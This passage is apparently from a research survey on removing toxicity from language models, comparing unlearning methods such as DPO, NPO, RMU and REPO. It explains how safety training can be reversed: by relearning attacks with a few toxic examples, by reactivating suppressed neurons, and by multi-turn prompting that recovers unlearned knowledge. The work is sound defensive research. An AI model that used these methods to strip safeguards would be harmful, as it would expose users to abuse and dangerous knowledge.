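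Toxic text is also spread over too many documents for a developer to find all of it. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods that assume a complete forget set failed badly when researchers had found only some of the corrupted training data. A method for unlearning toxicity therefore has to generalise from the examples it gets.

Unlearning that generalises too far damages a model's handling of harmless text, because most of the words in an insult are ordinary ones. Text about the groups that abuse often targets is particularly at risk. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) trained a classifier to label all sentences about LGBTQ groups as harmless, then tried to make it unlearn this for the toxic ones. After treatment with SalUn, an established method, the classifier called only 13.7% of the toxic sentences harmless, but its accuracy on harmless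 sentences about the same groups also fell substantially. The paper's own method kept accuracy at 88.9% on those harmless sentences and 92.7% on unrelated ones. A classifier only labels text, but a model that writes text could similarly lose the ability to discuss a group when it unlearns insults about that group.

Researchers who work on existing models rarely have the original training data, so they usually take toxic examples from a public dataset. As Triantafillou and colleagues note, the model may never have trained on those examples. In that case the examples have no influence to remove, and the only meaningful goal is to change the model's behaviour.

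### Training further on clean text

The oldest method needs no forget set. The developer simply continues ordinary training on clean text, minimising

L = −E[log π(x)]

where π(x) is the probability the model gives to a clean text x, and E means the average over all such texts.

In 2020, for example, Gehman and colleagues further trained GPT-2 on about 150,000 mild documents. This lowered toxicity probability from 0.88 to 0.59 on toxic prompts and from 0.48 to 0.23 on non-toxic ones. If all prompts of the same kind were equally likely to produce a toxic continuation, the rate of toxic continuations would have fallen to roughly 40% of its original level for both kinds. About the same share remained when Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 with their strictest threshold, even though GPT-2 had already been trained on the toxic text.

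Gehman and colleagues also blocked GPT-2 from writing any word on a list of slurs and profanity. Toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell only to 0.81, so most of the toxicity did not depend on those words.

Training on clean text affects toxic output only indirectly. Each training step makes the word that follows in the text more likely and its alternatives less likely, so an insult loses probability mainly after openings similar to those in the clean text. Few of those openings are hostile, which may be why the copy of GPT-2 trained on clean text still produced toxic continuations for more than half of the toxic prompts.

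A narrow set of clean text can also make a model less fluent. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, had a dataset that paired a toxic and a non-toxic continuation for each prompt. When they trained the smallest GPT-2 on the non-toxic ones alone, its average toxicity score fell only from 0.51 to 0.45, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28 to 46. (The paper's prose gives 34, but its table lists that figure for a different method.)

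### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set. If π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to a toxic continuation y after a prompt x, the method minimises

L_GA = E[log π(y | x)]

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) explains that this formula has no built-in stopping point. IF-Guide's penalty has the same weakness. The downward push on a token's logit is 1 − p, so it grows as the token's probability p falls, from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.999 at p = 0.001. This soon damages the model's predictions on other text.

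Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it succeeds. It compares the current model π with the original model π₀:

L_NPO = −(2/β) · E[log σ(−βr)], where r = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

NPO's push is 2σ(βr) times as strong as gradient ascent's, where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) and β is a constant that the developer chooses. At the start, r is 0 and the two pushes are equally strong. With β = 1, once the toxic continuation is 100 times less likely than it was originally, NPO's push is only about 2% as strong as gradient ascent's.

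Developers usually add a second term, λ·L_retain, to either method to penalise changes in the model's behaviour on the retain set. A larger λ protects general ability but makes the model harder to change.

Both methods specify what the model should not write but not what it should write instead. When gradient ascent lowers one token's logit, it raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternatives gain the most. If the most likely alternative to an insult is another insult, the model may switch to that one. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem with facts. After gradient ascent or NPO, models stopped producing the exact sentences they had been trained to forget, but still expressed the same information in other words.

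This matters less when the aim is to stop a model from reciting a particular text. Di Gennaro and colleagues stop training once most tokens in the forget set are no longer much more likely than their alternatives, and prove that this limits the chance of exact repetition. For example, if at least 18 of a sentence's 20 tokens each have a probability of 0.5 or less, the chance of the model writing the whole sentence is at most 0.5^18, or about 1 in 260,000. That guarantee would be useful for a page from a novel, but it doesn't cover insults worded differently from those in the forget set.

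### Scrambling internal representations

Other methods change a model's activations instead of its output probabilities. RMU, which researchers developed for dangerous knowledge, combines two terms. On the forget set, it minimises

L_forget = E[Σ ‖M(t) − c·u‖²]

where M(t) is the model's list of activations at token t, u is a random direction, c sets how far to push, and the sum runs over the tokens in a text. On the retain set, a similar term keeps the activations close to those of the original model. When RMU works, the model's processing of the unwanted subject becomes scrambled, so it can no longer answer questions about it.

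*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tested this kind of objective on toxicity in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Toxicity fell by only 2% to 3% (apparently percentage points), possibly because a question about a virus already contains the unwanted subject, whereas after a harmless prompt nothing toxic appears until the model starts to write an insult.

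Atil and colleagues think the main reason is that models represent toxicity differently from facts. They trained a toxicity probe at each of several layers, which gave a direction for toxicity in that layer's activations. In Llama 3.1-8B, most pairs of directions from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction. A change in one layer may therefore leave the signal in other layers intact. Their objective for toxicity targets nine layers at once:

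L_forget = E[Σᵢ (Mᵢ · dᵢ)²]

Mᵢ denotes the activations of layer i at the last token of a toxic text, and dᵢ is that layer's toxicity direction. The loss is zero when the activations have no component along any of the nine directions. Unlike RMU, minimizing this loss removes a specific signal instead of replacing the activations with something random.

The new objective lowered toxicity by 6% to 24%, depending on the model. In tests on Llama, changing only one or two layers left toxicity near its original level, while changing three or more generally lowered it further, especially when those included middle and late layers. Each run took about an hour on up to four graphics processors, a tiny fraction of the computation needed for retraining.

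The benefit varied a lot between models. Atil and colleagues combine low toxicity and general knowledge into one score, where higher is better. It rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama, but only by 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three models. RMU did not improve the score for any of them. The classifier that judged the output came from the same project as the data for the probes, which may favour the new method.

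Sepahvand and colleagues got better results with RMU on smaller models. They also developed their own method, REPO, which trains a small classifier to tell from each token's activations whether the text is toxic, and trains the language model to make this impossible:

L = α·L_retain − (1 − α)·L_classifier

L_retain keeps the model's predictions on harmless continuations close to the original ones. The minus sign rewards the model when the classifier fails. These are the average toxicity scores on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts:

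| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.513 | 0.486 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.439 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.244 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.356 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.412 |
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.215 |

RMU lowered the average toxicity score by more than a quarter in both models, so it can reduce toxicity more than Atil and colleagues found. DPO did considerably better than RMU, and REPO did only slightly better than DPO. NPO more than halved toxicity in GPT-2 but barely changed Gemma, so success with one model is weak evidence of success with another. All these figures describe ordinary use, before anyone tries to bring the toxicity back.

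### Using the model's own toxic outputs

A public collection of insults may not match what a particular model would write. It can leave out things the model has learned and include others unrelated to the model's toxicity. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) therefore had Llama 3 8B Instruct write its own forget set. They searched automatically for instructions that produced highly toxic and varied responses, then used them to generate 89,497 samples. None of this text came from the model's training data, so the method targets the model's toxic behaviour rather than the influence of particular documents.

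They then trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the model's parameters, to imitate the toxic samples. Adding the adapter to the model would make it more toxic, so they subtracted it. To repair the damage to other abilities, they added an adapter trained on ordinary text, and finally subtracted a second toxic one:

new model = original − 3·(toxic adapter 1) + 0.3·(ordinary adapter) − 0.2·(toxic adapter 2)

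On a set of particularly difficult prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.73 to 0.34 after the first subtraction, rose to 0.47 after the repair and ended at 0.30. Perplexity was 7.2 at the start, 7.8 after the first subtraction, 6.9 after the repair and 7.6 at the end. The repair restored fluency but also some of the toxicity, which suggests that the two are hard to separate.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity, difficult prompts | Other prompts | Perplexity |
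|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.30 | 7.2 |
| RMU | 0.70 | 0.29 | 7.2 |
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.27 | 9.0 |
| Subtraction, public forget set | 0.45 | 0.19 | 10.4 |
| Reveal and Release | 0.30 | 0.18 | 7.6 |

The best evidence for using the model's own outputs as the forget set comes from a comparison by Xie and colleagues. They subtracted a single adapter and adjusted its strength so that toxicity was about the same for each forget set. Perplexity was 10.4 with the original texts from RealToxicityPrompts, but only 7.8 with the model's own responses to the same prompts. Unlearning may do less damage when the forget set resembles what the model would write, because the adapter then doesn't also learn the style of someone else's text.

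The difficult part of the test was small, with reported percentages that correspond to whole numbers out of 104 prompts. Both the test and much of the forget set used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, so the method may do less well on other kinds of text. With Mistral 7B Instruct, expected maximum toxicity on difficult prompts fell from 0.85 to 0.42, and perplexity rose from 5.0 to 5.7. Subtracting an adapter trained on the public forget set lowered toxicity further, to 0.34, but raised perplexity to 132, so the model could hardly predict ordinary text any more.

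The method takes far less compute than retraining, but the developer has to generate the forget set again for each model and find the right strength for each adapter by trial and error. The method also needs a classifier to recognise toxic responses during the search, so the forget set will probably omit any kind of abuse the classifier misses.

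## Why unlearned toxicity tends to return

A model can stop writing insults while keeping most of the internal mechanisms that produced them, so a small later change may bring the insults back. Researchers have looked for these mechanisms by comparing a network's internals before and after detoxification. They have also trained models that had undergone unlearning a little further to see what returns. The comparisons concern toxicity itself, but most of the further-training experiments concern factual knowledge.

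### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. For each token, the network keeps a running list x of 1,024 numbers, and every layer adds to it. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons. Each neuron has a key vector k and a value vector v, and together the neurons add

Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

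to the list. The key vector determines when a neuron is active, and the value vector determines what it contributes. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into something close to zero.

The researchers trained a probe on the last layer's activations, using 561,808 comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly, and they used its weights as a direction for toxicity. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction, out of roughly 98,000 in the network, and checked which words the top ones made more likely. One promoted swearwords, another "delusional" and "arrogant", and a third "shameful" and "coward".

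To test whether these vectors affect the output, they subtracted them one at a time from the last layer's activations while the model wrote. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke very toxic text, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 with a single value vector and to 0.245 with the probe's direction. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to about 23.5.

### How preference training works around them

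Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences. About 6,000 pairs were enough to lower the toxicity score to 0.208, yet the weights hardly changed. Every part of the network, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

Training had made the toxic neurons less active. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in x, which the researchers call an offset, and this moved x away from the toxic neurons' key vectors. Suppose x · k is 2 for a toxic neuron before training and 0.2 afterwards. The neuron's activation falls from about 1.95 to 0.12, although its key and value vectors are unchanged.

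If DPO leaves the toxic neurons intact but inactive, making them easier to activate should bring the toxicity back. When Lee and colleagues scaled up the key vectors of seven of these neurons, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, close to the original 0.453, with no loss of fluency. Changing seven neurons was therefore enough to undo DPO's effect, although the close match may be partly luck, since the same change would presumably make an untreated GPT-2 more toxic too.

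A later version of *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* added results for Llama 2, whose neurons have gates that can switch them off. DPO mostly closed the gates of the toxic neurons instead of bypassing them, which lowered toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138. Reactivating a few neurons raised it to between 0.217 and 0.244, reversing only a third to a half of the reduction, so the suppression in this model did not depend entirely on those neurons.

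Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, confirmed that changes to a few neurons explain only part of DPO's effect. In four untreated models, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network. DPO made slightly more than half of all neurons push the output less towards toxicity, and made the others push it more. When the researchers copied only the shifts that reduced toxicity, it fell further than with DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

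This corrects the explanation of how DPO works, but training again left the value vectors nearly unchanged. It is also consistent with Coalson and colleagues' layer-by-layer analysis, in which toxic words still gained probability inside a DPO-trained model until its last few layers.

An intact toxic neuron is not necessarily a fault, because a model needs some representation of swearwords to quote a rude character in a novel or recognise abuse in a comment section. The practical question is how little it takes to make the model routinely produce toxic text again.

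### Relearning as a test of erasure

Suppose a model could once answer questions about 100 unrelated facts but, after unlearning, gets them all wrong. A researcher then trains it on 80 of the facts. If it also starts to answer questions about the other 20 correctly, those answers must still have been somewhere in its weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024) based their test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* on this idea. They count a fact as removed only if the weights would be the same if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. A model that has lost this date should have the same weights, apart from random variation, as one that learned and then unlearned 1949 instead.

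"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The methods were applied to three sets of facts that the model had learned in pretraining, which covered the years of historical events, exam questions, and questions about dangerous knowledge. After unlearning, training the model on 628 of the facts restored its accuracy on 157 others to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same training.

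Guessing gives 25% accuracy on questions with four options, so this recovery rate can't fall to zero. If the original model scored 70%, a model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of about 36%. The observed 88% is far higher, so most of the information had evidently been hidden rather than removed. The dates still came back even when the researchers made unlearning with RMU so strong that accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%.

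Unlearning worked better on invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods. Experiments that teach a model something new and then unlearn it may therefore overstate how thoroughly a method would unlearn pretraining data, where most toxic text is.

### Why a little training is enough

Two papers from 2026 explain why unlearned facts return easily, and a third shows that they can return without any training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found that the form of the sentences in later training data can matter more than their subject for whether facts return. The researchers took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets. One contained other questions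 about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the questions whose answers the model was supposed to forget. The first dataset scored 0.23 for similarity to the forgotten material and the second scored 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1 based on how many characters differ.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the first dataset did not bring back the forgotten names, but training on the second restored them within a few steps. This seems to be because unlearning had suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more than the names that follow it. Fine-tuning on sentences with the same form restored the phrase, and the names came back with it.

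An earlier benchmark concluded that the subject of the text matters most, but it trained the model for longer on some datasets than on others. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues equalised the training, meaningless filler text restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as passages about him did. They propose paraphrasing the forget set so that no single sentence form dominates. After 50 steps of unlearning with the paraphrased questions, the names no longer returned, and the model remembered the other authors better.

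A forget set of insults might have the same weakness, though the experiments did not test this. Many insults share an opening such as "you are such a", so unlearning could suppress the opening more than the abuse that follows. Fine-tuning on harmless sentences with the same opening could then undo the unlearning.

In May, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked at the geometry of the activations. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few directions, called the dominant components. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these directions, and further training often reversed more than 90% of that change. Along the minor components, it reversed much less. In a simplified model of training, the share reversed after T steps is about

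1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a direction and c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant component, about 95% of the change disappears. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, only about 3% does.

The researchers therefore removed the dominant components when calculating the unlearning loss, so the method has to work on the minor ones. They tested this on Llama 3.1-8B, with a base method that pushes the outputs of each layer's neuron block away from their original direction. They also used an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates.

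| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after relearning | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base method | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| With filtered updates | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| With filtered updates and the new loss | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity and 64.0% on biology. Most of the improvement came from the earlier technique, and the new loss alone helped only slightly. With both, accuracy on the biology questions stayed close to guessing even after relearning, and the model lost little general knowledge. So unlearned facts do not have to return this easily. The tests covered only facts, and Xiao and colleagues did not test whether clever prompts could still extract the unlearned ones.

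Unlearned facts sometimes return without any further training. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) questioned models that had unlearned dangerous biology. After NPO, Llama 3 8B Instruct got 24.9% of multiple-choice questions right at the first attempt, no better than guessing. When the researchers told it which answers were wrong and let it try again, its score rose to 69.7%. Part of this rise is automatic, since random guessing would reach 50% with a second try among the three remaining options. More tellingly, the score rose to 47.8% when they only asked the model to reconsider, without saying whether it had been right.

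But the model may never have forgotten biology. NPO had also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 57.4% to 27.7%, so it had probably disrupted the way the model answers multiple-choice questions. The second request may have partly repaired that. The RMU version's score rose only from 26.9% to 31.9% when it was told of its mistakes, though it also seldom changed its answers. An earlier conversation alone usually added only a few points. Questions on an unrelated subject sometimes helped as much as questions about biology, which fits the finding that form matters.

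### Trying to erase the representation

REPO, which Sepahvand and colleagues published in February 2026, is the strongest response to these results for toxicity. It trains a language model so that a small classifier can no longer use the last layer's activations to distinguish toxic text from harmless text.

The reasoning is that a model calculates its next-token scores directly from these activations. If the activations are the same halfway through an insult as halfway through a harmless sentence, the predictions will be the same too, and the model can't reliably continue the insult.

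Sepahvand and colleagues tested how well the effect lasts by fine-tuning each treated model on ten toxic examples. The table gives average toxicity scores on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Before treatment, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium, treated | GPT-2 Medium, after relearning | Gemma 2B, treated | Gemma 2B, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
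| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.215 | 0.257 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.439 | 0.461 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.412 | 0.402 |

Ten examples undid 29% of REPO's improvement in GPT-2 and 15% in Gemma, compared with 46% and 25% of DPO's. An automated search for text that provokes toxic output raised the toxicity of the DPO version of GPT-2 to 0.660, while the REPO version stayed at 0.208.

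REPO did less well when Sepahvand and colleagues cancelled the average shift in activations that each method had introduced. In GPT-2, toxicity rose to 0.308 with REPO and 0.315 with DPO, so about a third of REPO's effect in that model also seems to be a removable offset. In Gemma, cancelling the shift made almost no difference to either method.

The method reduces fluency only slightly. In GPT-2 Small, toxicity fell from 0.512 to 0.191, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2. Gemma's score on a test of general knowledge stayed at about 42%. By contrast, RMU's output on toxic prompts was largely unintelligible, which may explain some of its lower toxicity.

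Sepahvand and colleagues describe REPO as erasing the representations that produce harmful text, but their measurements only partly support this. REPO changed the weights more than DPO or NPO did, especially in later layers, yet the key and value vectors of the most toxic neurons remained almost the same, as they had after DPO. REPO seems to be a more durable form of suppression, with some real changes to the network, rather than complete erasure. The relearning test was also mild, using at most 50 toxic examples, whereas filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning biology for up to 300 million tokens.

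### Does relearning toxicity mean it was still there?

Relearning tests work less well for toxicity than for facts. Training a model on 80 dates can't teach it 20 unrelated ones, but training it on ten insults can teach it to be insulting in general. Deeb and Roger point out that their test doesn't suit skills such as coding, because it is hard to divide a skill into independent parts, and the same is true of toxicity.

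After ten toxic examples, the GPT-2 model treated with circuit breaking, a rival to REPO, scored 0.678, above the 0.513 it had scored before any unlearning. Undoing the unlearning would only have returned the score to 0.513, so the examples must have taught the model some new toxicity or damaged it in some other way.

A fair test must compare the unlearned model with one that has never seen toxic text. If the unlearned model became toxic after training on ten toxic examples and the clean model needed a thousand, the unlearned model would have retained most of its toxicity. If both needed about the same number, the unlearning would have been as thorough as removing the data. Sepahvand and colleagues compared unlearning methods only with one another, and the older filtering studies did not include such a test either.

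There is good evidence that DPO leaves the neurons relevant to toxicity in place and that reactivating them restores much of the behaviour. Treated models also become more toxic after very little training on abuse, but it is unknown how much of that toxicity was left over from pretraining. The explanations based on sentence form and dominant components come from studies of unlearning facts. They may well apply to toxicity, but it is unsafe to assume this, because Atil and colleagues found that methods designed for knowledge can work poorly on toxicity.

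### Training a fresh model on the outputs

If toxicity returns because unlearning leaves harmful abilities in the network, a developer can avoid carrying them over by training a new network. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. When the teacher has been through unlearning, the student learns the teacher's remaining behavior, and distillation doesn't train it to develop abilities that never appear in the teacher's outputs.

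In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an existing model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted data, but its old abilities quickly returned. A model that started from random weights was much more resistant to regaining them. To save computation, they also tried starting from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise destroyed more of the hidden ability but required more training to repair the model's other abilities.

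At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computation. For a model that took three months to train, that would be about two more months on the same hardware. The method also needs much less labelling than filtering does, since it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The experiments covered languages, arithmetic and dangerous knowledge, not toxicity. A student model would also learn any rudeness left in the teacher's output, so a developer would probably want to screen that output first. Even then, the student could still put insults together from harmless words, as models trained on filtered text seem to do.

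### When suppression is enough

Suppression can be enough for a model that runs only on a company's own servers. Users can't change its weights or activations, so idle toxic neurons matter only if a prompt activates them. The company can also screen every output, which worked better than any training filter in experiments by Welbl and colleagues. Pan and Wang's results suggest that a company should test such a system over several turns of conversation as well as on single prompts.

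Hosting offers less protection if customers can fine-tune the model. A company could refuse training data on forbidden subjects, but Yoon, Hong and colleagues warn that this would miss harmless-looking data that resembles the forgotten material only in form. They also found that safety training with methods such as DPO was far more vulnerable to such data than unlearning methods were. The company can still screen the fine-tuned model's output.

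Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can turn off the screening and train the model further. Deeb and Roger note that safety may not require complete removal if the information is hard enough to reach. But when the further training takes only ten examples and a few minutes of computing, it is not much of an obstacle.

Even perfectly erasing toxicity would do little to stop someone who wants an abusive model, because they can easily find abusive text and train the model on it. In an experiment by Gehman and colleagues, further training on such text made GPT-2 far more toxic. Dangerous knowledge is harder to restore because suitable training data is harder to get.

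Durable unlearning is more useful to people who fine-tune an open model for an ordinary purpose, such as answering customers, and don't want toxic outputs to return by accident. Sepahvand and colleagues tested a similar case by fine-tuning their treated models on a small set of harmless examples. In GPT-2, toxicity rose only from 0.224 to 0.237 after DPO and from 0.206 to 0.207 after REPO. In Gemma, it rose from 0.244 to 0.304 after DPO and again hardly at all after REPO. But the harmless examples came from the same dataset that had supplied the examples of good behaviour during unlearning, so real customer emails, some of them angry, would be a harder test.
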